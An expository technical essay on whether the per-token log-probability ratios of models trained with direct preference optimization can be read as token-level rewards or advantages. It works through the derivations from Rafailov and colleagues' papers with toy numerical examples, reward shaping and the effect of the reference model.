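# Per-token rewards read from the log-probability ratios of models trained with direct preference optimization

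## Direct preference optimization and the per-token log ratio

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements that one response is better than another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure developers had been using to turn raw language models into assistants.

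DPO starts from a reference model and produces a trained one, and both assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To get the per-token log ratio, we divide the trained model's probability for a token by the reference model's, take the logarithm and multiply by a constant. The ratio is positive where training made the token more likely and negative where training made it less likely. Many methods use it as a reward for that token or as a measure of how much the token matters. This gives a score for each token with almost no extra work, even though people judged only whole responses. It is much harder to establish whether the score tracks the quality of the text or mostly its wording and the probabilities involved.

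### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce a response, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

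$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response, and $\pi$ is the model. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

A model first learns these probabilities from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, by raising the probability of whatever token came next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this procedure gives every token equal weight, whatever its quality. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same procedure to hand-picked prompts with good responses. The fine-tuned model is usually the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

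### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Good responses are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two responses they prefer. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser").

To turn such choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons and which also serves to rank chess players and sports teams. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

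$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gap between the two scores is 0, each response is equally likely to win. The higher-scored response wins about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Adding 10 to both scores does not change these probabilities. The score belongs to the response as a whole, and the model does not divide it among the words.

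### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older procedure has three stages. After supervised fine-tuning, people compare responses from the fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues report that in OpenAI's version, labellers typically ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. The developers then train an explicit reward model, a copy of the language model with an added output layer that returns a single number, to fit its scores to the human choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

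Left alone, that last stage goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it saw in training. So the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means an average over responses that the model writes. The average on the right is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to increase reward.

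Developers usually optimise this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses from the current model, scores them, and raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected while lowering the probability of the rest. The expected result comes from the value model, another network that learns to predict the final score from the text so far. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update. Once an update has moved a token's probability outside a narrow band around its old value, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction. The procedure keeps four models in memory.

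The reward model gives one score at the end of the response, and every earlier token earns zero. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, the update for every token is multiplied by the score of the whole response. Suppose a 200-token answer contains one wrong date and gets a low score. The date and the 199 harmless tokens all get the same downward push, and only averaging over many sampled answers, some with the right date, separates them. The value model speeds this up, but it also has to learn from scores given at the end. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, where credit is the share of a response's reward that goes to one token or step. A trustworthy score for each token would solve much of it, which explains the interest in the log ratio.

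### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO rests on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

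Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, since the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1. The optimal model gives them probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, so their log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.62, to each log ratio recovers the rewards. Because this constant is the same for both responses, the difference between the log ratios equals the difference between the rewards.

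Bradley-Terry needs only the gap. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Let the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, take the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\hat r_w$ for β times the winner's log ratio:

$$\hat r_w=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

With $\hat r_l$ as the same quantity for the loser, the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs, is

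$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big)$$

Each of the two terms inside the bracket is an *implicit reward*. DPO fits implicit rewards to preferences just as the older procedure fits an explicit reward model, except that the language model itself plays the part of the reward model and no reinforcement learning follows. The default β in the 2023 experiments was 0.1, with 0.5 for summarization. (A reader who consults the 2024 paper by partly the same group, *From r to Q*, will find its summary of this step without the division by β in the exponent and with $Z(x)$ where $\beta\log Z(x)$ belongs. The form above is the consistent one.)

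Implicit rewards can rank responses to the same prompt but can't compare responses to different prompts, because the missing constant cancels only within a prompt. In the toy case, rewards of 11 and 10 would give the same preferences and the same optimal model as 1 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a log ratio can express exactly one reward in each such family of equivalent rewards, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests several kinds of reward models, ignores the constant because it cancels when two responses share a prompt.

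In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one in about 61% of comparisons at the model's best setting, against 57% for PPO. GPT-4 compared whole summaries, so the result is not evidence about the score of any single token.

### Splitting the implicit reward into tokens

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the trained model gives to the token at position $t$ after the text before it, and let $q_t$ be the reference model's probability for the same token. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the implicit reward splits accordingly:

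$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Each term on the right is a per-token log ratio. For example, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the response is "It is Canberra.", β is 0.1, and the full stop is the last token. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Per-token log ratio |
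|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.022 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.069 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.144 | 0.230 | +0.047 |

"Canberra" gets the highest number, as one would hope. "It" gets a negative number although nothing is wrong with it. Perhaps the trained model now tends to open with the city's name, which makes "It" less likely. Anyone who reads the column as quality scores would conclude that "It" is a small mistake.

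The split into per-token terms is arithmetic, so it holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary, whether or not either was trained on preferences. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook that covers DPO before turning to image generators, even defines an implicit reward from any policy, and the policy is then automatically optimal for that reward. Calling the terms of the sum "rewards" is a further claim, that each term measures how much its token made the response better or worse.

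Training gives this claim less support than one might think. Wang and colleagues derive the force that the DPO loss exerts on each token as $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. The loss pushes the winner's tokens up and the loser's tokens down, and the force is the same for every token in a response. At the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero, it is β/2. No label singles out a token, so any difference between "It" and "Canberra" after training must come from how the network responds to a uniform push over many pairs.

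Authors disagree about how to interpret the terms. *Se-DPO* (2026) describes them as a token-level reward that DPO learns implicitly, so a high value counts in a token's favour. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) writes out the same sum without the factor β, and treats large values in a rejected response as a typical sign that the model has put too much confidence in poor text.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

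The most careful argument for calling the per-token log ratio a reward comes from reinforcement learning. DPO's derivation treats the entire response as a single choice, which makes it a bandit problem. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the response as a chain of decisions, one per token. The *state* is the prompt plus the text so far, the *action* is the next token, and each action appends its token to the state.

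The remaining definitions use the response "It is Canberra." as an example. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 if the finished answer names the right city and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after writing "It is", the model continues with "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time.

- The *reward* is what a single action earns on the spot. "It", "is" and "Canberra" earn 0, and the full stop earns 1.
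- The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from there on, if the model keeps writing in its usual way. After "It is" the value is 0.8.
- The *Q-function* gives the total reward to expect after taking one particular action in a state. In the state "It is", the Q-function is 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney".
- The *advantage* is the Q-function minus the value. It is +0.2 for "Canberra" and −0.8 for "Sydney".

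The reward is on the full stop, where it is useless as feedback. The advantage of the full stop is zero, because once "Canberra" is in the text, the answer is right whatever follows. The advantage is on "Canberra", the word that made the answer right, so advantages are much closer to what people want from a per-token score than rewards in the strict sense are. When the objective includes the divergence penalty, these quantities have "soft" versions that subtract the expected penalty from future reward. The 2024 paper rederives DPO in these terms and concludes that the per-token log ratio of an optimal model is a soft advantage.

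Someone who wants to use per-token log ratios still has to settle a good deal, roughly in this order:

1. Under what assumptions is the log ratio an advantage, and for which reward?
2. How much of the division among tokens do judgements on whole responses determine?
3. Which two models, which β and which stretch of text should go into the computation?
4. Where there are no preference pairs, can labels of final answers as right or wrong train a usable scorer of steps?
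5. How far do the scores move when the wording or formatting changes and the content stays the same?
6. Do low scores fall on actual errors?
7. Does PPO train better models when it receives the log ratio at every token in place of one score at the end?
8. Should the preference loss itself treat tokens differently, and if so, should the weights come from other models or from the model's own signals?

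## Why the log ratio can be read as an advantage

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, shows that an optimal model's per-token log ratio equals its soft advantage. It does this by applying the formula for the best model under a divergence penalty to each token instead of to the whole response. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) had already derived the same equality for control problems such as robotics, where a system first copies demonstrations and then needs a reward to improve on them.

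### The objective, one token at a time

Let $s_0$ be the prompt, $a_t$ the token chosen in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ the text with that token appended. A response of $T$ tokens ends in $s_T$. Each token has a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and these add up to the reward of the response. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists this split as an assumption, but any reward on whole responses satisfies it, since the last token can be assigned the whole reward and every other token zero. So the assumption doesn't determine which tokens deserve the reward.

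The divergence penalty splits into tokens just as the implicit reward does:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the most that this objective can still yield from state $s$ onwards. Nothing follows the end of a response, so $V^*(s_T)=0$. The soft Q-function is the reward for a token plus the value of the state it leads to:

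$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

This formula doesn't need the average over possible next states that most decision problems require, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token.

In any state $s$, the model now has to pick next-token probabilities that make the average of $Q^*$ as large as possible, minus β times the divergence from the reference model. This is the whole-response problem again, with tokens in place of responses and $Q^*$ in place of the reward, so it has the same solution:

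$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta},\qquad V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

The value $V^*$ is a soft maximum of $Q^*$ over the possible tokens. It is close to the $Q^*$ of the best token when β is small and to the average of $Q^*$ under the reference model when β is large. The formulas for $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are the soft Bellman equations, and one can solve them backwards from the last token.

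### From the Bellman equations to the log ratio

Dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, taking logarithms and putting in the definition of $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The left side is the per-token log ratio, and the middle is the advantage. The right side shows that a token can have a high advantage either by earning reward immediately or by taking the text to a state from which more reward can be earned.

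When one adds this up over a response, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. The last value is zero, so only the first survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_0)$$

The implicit reward is therefore the true reward minus the value of the prompt. That value replaces $\beta\log Z(x)$ and also cancels within a pair, so the DPO loss is unchanged. This means people can apply the token-level reading to existing DPO models without retraining them.

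### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The reference model gives each token probability ½ in every state, and β = 1. The response "aa" gets a reward of ln 3 (about 1.099) at the second token, and the other three responses get 0.

The calculation starts with the second token. After "a", that token has a $Q^*$ of ln 3 if it is a and 0 if it is b, so the value of the state is ln(½·3 + ½·1) = ln 2, or 0.693. After "b", no reward is possible, so the value is 0. The first token therefore has a $Q^*$ of ln 2 for a and 0 for b, and the value of the prompt is ln(½·2 + ½·1) = ln 1.5, or 0.405.

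| Text so far | Next token | Reward | Q | Value of the state | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | a | 0 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 2/3 | 0.288 |
| (prompt only) | b | 0 | 0 | 0.405 | 1/3 | −0.405 |
| a | a | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 3/4 | 0.405 |
| a | b | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1/4 | −0.693 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Both Bellman steps for "aa" hold. For the first token, the reward of 0 plus the next value of ln 2 minus the current value of ln 1.5 is ln(4/3) = 0.288, which equals the log of the probability ratio, since 2/3 divided by 1/2 is 4/3. For the second token, ln 3 + 0 − ln 2 = ln 1.5 = 0.405, and 3/4 divided by 1/2 is 1.5. The two log ratios add up to 0.693, which is the reward of 1.099 minus the prompt's value of 0.405, up to rounding. The whole-response formula and the product of the token probabilities in the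 table both give "aa" probability 1/2 and each of the other responses 1/6.

The first a earns no reward and still gets 0.288, because it keeps "aa" possible. The response "ab" gets 0.288 and then −0.693, for a total of −0.405. The response "ba" also totals −0.405, but all of it falls on the first token. The second a therefore scores 0.405 in "aa" and 0 in "ba", which is correct because the second letter no longer matters after a first b. This is attractive for finding errors, because each failed response loses its points at the token that made success impossible.

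The log ratio depends on the reference model more than one might like. Suppose the reference model already chose a with probability 0.9 after "a", and everything else stayed the same. The second a in "aa" still earns the entire reward, but its log ratio drops from 0.405 to 0.069. The reference model would nearly always have written that token, so the expected reward hardly rises when it appears. A correct token to which the reference model already gave a high probability therefore scores near zero, and a reader who treats the score as a measure of quality will think the token unimportant.

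### Reward, Q-function and advantage

Under the definitions above, the advantage is the log ratio. The Q-function is the log ratio plus a number that depends only on the state. The reward generally differs from both, and recovering it from the log ratio also requires the values of two neighbouring states.

The subtitle of *From r to Q* calls a language model "secretly a Q-function", and this uses a slightly different Q. A language model's last layer outputs a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues add $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ to the Q-function:

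$$\tilde Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$$

This comes from splitting the penalty into two parts, a bonus for tokens that are likely under the reference model and a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) writes out the split line by line. With $\tilde Q$, the optimal probabilities are exactly a softmax, so β times the logits equals $\tilde Q$ up to a constant in each state. The constant can take any value because adding the same number to all the logits in a state doesn't change the probabilities.

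Under the paper's definitions of Q and V, $\tilde Q-V^*$ equals $\beta\log\pi^*$, not the log ratio that the paper calls the optimal advantage. Following those definitions would mean scoring tokens by plain log probabilities, which are never positive. The first a in the example would score −0.405 instead of 0.288. Watson and colleagues leave the reference term out of Q, which makes the difference exactly the log ratio.

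The shift also affects state values computed from a trained model. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a DPO model's logits as soft Q-values and computes each state's value from them. These values include the arbitrary shift, which the DPO loss doesn't constrain because the loss depends only on probabilities.

Q depends on which model writes the rest of the response. *TokenRatio* (2026) also has Q equal to the log ratio plus a term per state, but defines Q under the reference policy. If this means the reference model finishes the text, the first a in the example has a Q of ½·ln 3 = 0.549 instead of 0.693, and its log ratio becomes 0.237. The state values cancel along the response only if the optimal model finishes it. With the reference model, the log ratios sum to −0.456 for "ab" and −0.312 for "ba", although both responses have a reward of 0.

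This literature uses the terms "reward" and "advantage" loosely. Yang and colleagues derive the full equation, which includes both values, then drop the values and call the remainder a token-level reward function. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes DPO as treating the advantage as an immediate reward. Neither description is wrong, because the log ratio does work as a reward in a sense that Theorem 1 of *From r to Q* makes precise, but it is a different function from the reward that the derivation started with.

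### What Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 prove

Lemma 1 states that rewards and optimal Q-functions match one to one when the reference model and β are fixed. If two different rewards had the same Q-function, there would be a place in some response where they differ but agree on everything that can follow. The next state would then have the same value under both, so $Q^*$, which is the reward plus the next state's value, would differ at that place, a contradiction. In the other direction, any table of Q-values gives a reward, because one can compute $V^*$ from the table and subtract the next state's value from each entry. The proof needs a process that never returns to an earlier state, which holds for text generation because the text only gets longer. Earlier results of this kind relied on discounting future rewards, which developers of language models usually don't do.

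It follows that every language model is optimal for some reward, which can be found by treating the model's logits as Q-values and solving for the reward. The model's own log ratio is one such reward. With this reward, the value of every state is β log 1 = 0, so the log ratio is both the reward and the advantage. A model that answers every question with an insult is optimal for a reward that favours insults, and the reference model is optimal for a reward of zero on every token.

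Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had proved a stronger statement for a related setting, with discounting and with a bonus for randomness in place of the reference model. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and for any value function, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with those values. So the log ratio of every trained model, including a bad one, is the optimal advantage for some reward. The lemma therefore can't support the claim that a high score marks good text. Support for that claim has to come from the preference data and from how well training fits them.

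Theorem 1 connects the argument to those data. Take any reward on tokens, and let people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry with the summed rewards as scores. Then the log ratio of the optimal model, used as a reward, produces exactly the same preferences and has the same optimal model. In the example, the true rewards of "aa" and "ab" differ by 1.099, and so do the sums of their log ratios, 0.693 and −0.405. Either way, people would pick "aa" 75% of the time. DPO can only ever represent rewards that have the form of an advantage, and the theorem shows that this restriction costs nothing in the preferences it can express. (Other rewards would fit just as well, one for each function of the state, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves for its setting.)

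This result is about what DPO could represent. Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned advantage is to the true reward's advantage, and Yang and colleagues attach nearly the same caveat to their version of the theorem. The direct evidence on individual tokens in *From r to Q* consists of a few summaries with coloured tokens.

### What the argument assumes

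The biggest assumption is that the trained model is optimal. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, worked out what happens when it isn't. Any model implies some Q-function, which they call $f$, and some value function $V_f$ that belongs to it. The implicit reward is then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)-V_f(s_0)+\sum_{t}\Big(f(s_t,a_t)-r(s_t,a_t)-V_f(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

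The terms in the last sum are Bellman errors. Each one measures how far the implied Q-value of a token is from the reward plus the next state's value. For the optimal model they are all zero, and the expression reduces to the earlier result.

A model for the two-token example could learn the second step perfectly but still pick the first token at random. Its log ratios for "aa" would be 0 and 0.405, so the second a would get credit for completing "aa" but the first a would get none for making it possible. The first a has a Bellman error of −0.693, because its implied Q-value is 0 while the value of the next state is ln 2. The log ratios are therefore not advantages for the true reward. This can't be detected from the log ratios alone, because by Lemma 1 they are valid advantages for another reward.

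Xie and colleagues interpret DPO training as implicitly shrinking the Bellman errors. They assume that the family of models under training contains the optimal one, which may be fair for a large network. They also give a reason for doubt by constructing a problem with two possible one-token answers, where the reference model rarely gives the better one. Even if DPO collects fresh preferences on the current model's own responses in every round, its models can, with constant probability, stay at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01 that is around 134,000 rounds. The construction only works for β below about 0.087, which excludes the usual default of 0.1, so the result is a reason for caution when β is small and good answers are rare, but it does not show that ordinary DPO models have this problem.

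When each pair in an ordinary preference dataset has a single label, the DPO loss for a pair keeps falling however large the gap between the implicit rewards becomes. The absolute size of the log ratios then depends on the overlap between pairs, the limits of the network and when the developers stop training, so it should not be read as an amount of reward.

Watson and colleagues faced a related problem in control. They wanted a log ratio that is positive for demonstrated actions, negative for other actions in the same states, and zero in states the demonstrations never reach. The zeros require the trained policy to revert to the reference policy outside the data, so they built special network architectures that make it do this. The DPO loss, however, has no term for text outside the preference pairs, so the log ratio on such text depends on how the network generalises.

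The derivation next assumes the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward it recovers is whatever score best reproduces the choices people made. If the labellers like long answers, length raises the reward. Random labelling mistakes shrink the reward. If a tenth of the labels in the example were flipped at random, people would appear to pick "aa" 70% of the time instead of 75%, and the fitted reward would be 0.847 instead of 1.099.

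The two responses must share a prompt, and both must run to the end. If a length limit cuts one off in mid-sentence, its last value is not zero. Each token in a response also has its own baseline, which is the value of the text before it. Two tokens that both score 0.3 are therefore equal improvements over different expectations.

Finally, the chosen token must fully determine the next state. Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO objective is otherwise unsuitable without further changes. If the next state is partly random, $Q^*$ contains the average value of the possible next states, while the response continues from the one that occurred. The difference between that state's value and the average is due to chance, and it stays in the sum. This matters for conversations, where the user writes part of the text, and for agents that call search engines or other software. *From r to Q* names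 both as promising applications and suggests that DPO on an agent's complete record could teach it to explore optimally. On Xie and colleagues' analysis, the equality would fail in these settings without a correction.

### Searching for reward by searching for likelihood

The derivation also makes a prediction about decoding, the step in which software picks the actual tokens. Several methods look for good text by searching over continuations with the help of a reward model and a separately trained value function. Suppose such a search looks for the $K+1$ tokens that maximise reward plus the reference term, and adds the value of the state where it stops. With the log-ratio equation for $r$, the intermediate values cancel again:

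$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)+V^*(s_{K+1})=V^*(s_0)+\beta\sum_{t=0}^{K}\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The prompt's value is the same for every candidate, so the text that scores best in this search is the text to which the optimal model gives the highest probability. (The paper gives the value a minus sign, which doesn't affect the search.) A developer with a good DPO model could therefore skip the reward model and the value function and just look for text that is likely under the DPO model. The quantity on the left includes the reference term. A search for the largest implicit reward alone would leave that term out, and could favour text that is very improbable under the reference model.

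The same algebra can be used to score unfinished text. The log ratios of the first few tokens add up to the reward received so far plus the value of the current state, minus the value of the prompt. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses such partial sums to judge how promising a beginning is. In the two-token example, the beginnings "a" and "b" score 0.288 and −0.405, which ranks them correctly before any reward has arrived.

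Rafailov and colleagues apply the result to proxy tuning, which multiplies a large model's probability for each possible next token by a ratio raised to a power. The ratio is a small tuned model's probability for that token divided by a small untuned model's. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this ratio as encoding the small model's advantage, so that proxy tuning steers the large model with a critic of individual tokens, much like methods that explicitly train one.

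They tested the decoding prediction with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial texts, extends each by one token, and again keeps the most likely. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, at three values of β. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared the model's summary with the one people had preferred in the dataset. The model's win rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher with five beams than with one, a gain the paper describes as comparable to what others had reported for search with a trained value function. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, although GPT-4 is known to favor long answers.

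The gain at five beams is too large to be sampling noise, since a single win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 points. It supports the theory less strongly, because likelier text from a model trained on preferences might well be better even if the log ratio were not an advantage. The paper also reports no beam search on the reference model for comparison. Like the 2023 comparison with PPO, the test evaluates whole summaries, not the scores of single tokens.

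The decline beyond five beams seems to me the more informative half of the result for testing the theory. A wider search should generally find text that scores at least as high on the learned objective, so at that point the learned objective and GPT-4's judgement no longer agreed. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, the tendency of a search to find the places where a learned reward is wrong. They suspect that another method, V-STaR, avoids some of the problem because a separate model proposes the candidate solutions and the DPO model only ranks them.

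## What whole-response preferences leave undetermined

An optimal model's log ratios reproduce people's choices between whole responses, but so do many other ways of dividing credit among the tokens, so the preferences don't determine a unique per-token reward. They also don't determine which reference model to compare against, although that choice changes every score. A real dataset contains so few of the possible response pairs that models with very different log ratios can fit it equally well. Only some of this ambiguity is harmful, and how much depends on how the scores are used.

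### Rewards with the same totals

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two responses' total rewards. Two per-token rewards $r$ and $r'$ therefore imply the same preferences if, for every complete response to a prompt, the total under $r'$ is lower than the total under $r$ by the same constant $k$, which may be zero.

In text generation, any two such rewards have a simple relation. Only one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to a given prefix $s_t$, so adding up the differences between $r'$ and $r$ along the way gives a single number for that prefix:

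$$\Phi(s_t)=k+\sum_{i<t}\big(r'(s_i,a_i)-r(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

Each further token changes $\Phi$ by the difference between the two rewards at that token, which means

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Over a complete response the differences add up to $-k$, so $\Phi$ is zero at the end. Conversely, any $\Phi$ that is zero at the end of every response gives a reward with the same preferences, because its changes over a response add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt.

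This is potential-based shaping, with $\Phi$ as the potential. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding the change in a potential to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision problem, any other change except rescaling can make a worse policy come out best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that a shaping reward should not reward an agent for going round in a loop. Text generation never returns to an earlier prefix, so every change to a per-token reward can be written as a change in a potential. Such a change is a harmless redistribution, rather than a real change in the reward, exactly when $\Phi$ has the same value at the end of every response.

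The 1999 result concerns ordinary rewards without a divergence penalty, but it also holds with one, because the penalty depends on the model's probabilities and not on the reward. The change in reward therefore still lowers the objective by $k$ for every model, and the same model remains the best.

The two-token example has three unfinished prefixes (the prompt, "a" and "b"), and $\Phi$ can be chosen freely for each. In the table, $\Phi$ is zero for the prompt and "b". Setting $\Phi$ to 0.549 after "a" splits the reward of "aa" evenly between its two tokens, while setting it to −1 penalises the first a.

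| Text so far | Next token | Original reward | Even split | Penalty on the first a | Log ratio for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | a | 0 | 0.549 | −1 | 0.288 |
| (prompt only) | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.405 |
| a | a | 1.099 | 0.549 | 2.099 | 0.405 |
| a | b | 0 | −0.549 | 1 | −0.693 |
| b | a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards give "aa" a total of 1.099 (up to rounding) and every other response 0. In the third, the b that makes "ab" fail gets a reward of 1, and the a that makes success possible gets −1. This is not a sensible account of what went wrong in "ab", but it fits people's choices perfectly. The freedom to move credit between tokens is limited, because responses with the same beginning share the same potential there. Any credit moved onto the first a in "aa" is also moved onto the first a in "ab".

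Shaping doesn't change the log ratios because it lowers the soft Q-function and the soft value of a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the advantage is the difference between them. For example, with the penalty on the first a, the value after "a" rises from 0.693 to 1.693, and the second a still scores 2.099 − 1.693 ≈ 0.405.

### The same reward with a different reference model

If the reward stays the same but the reference model gives the second a in "aa" a probability of 0.9, that token scores 0.069 instead of 0.405. Other scores change too, because the value after "a" becomes ln(0.9·3 + 0.1·1) = ln 2.8, or 1.030, and the value of the prompt becomes ln 1.9, or 0.642.

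| Text so far | Next token | Log ratio, reference 0.5 | Log ratio, reference 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | a | 0.288 | 0.388 |
| (prompt only) | b | −0.405 | −0.642 |
| a | a | 0.405 | 0.069 |
| a | b | −0.693 | −1.030 |

The first a now gets 85% of the credit for "aa", up from 42%. The new reference model nearly always completes "aa" once it has written the first a, so most of the gain comes from writing that first a. The totals of all four responses fall by the same 0.236, so the two sets of scores are shapings of one another and imply the same preferences.

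The coefficient β also affects how the reward is divided among tokens. With the original reference model and β = 0.1, DPO's usual default, each a in "aa" scores 0.069.

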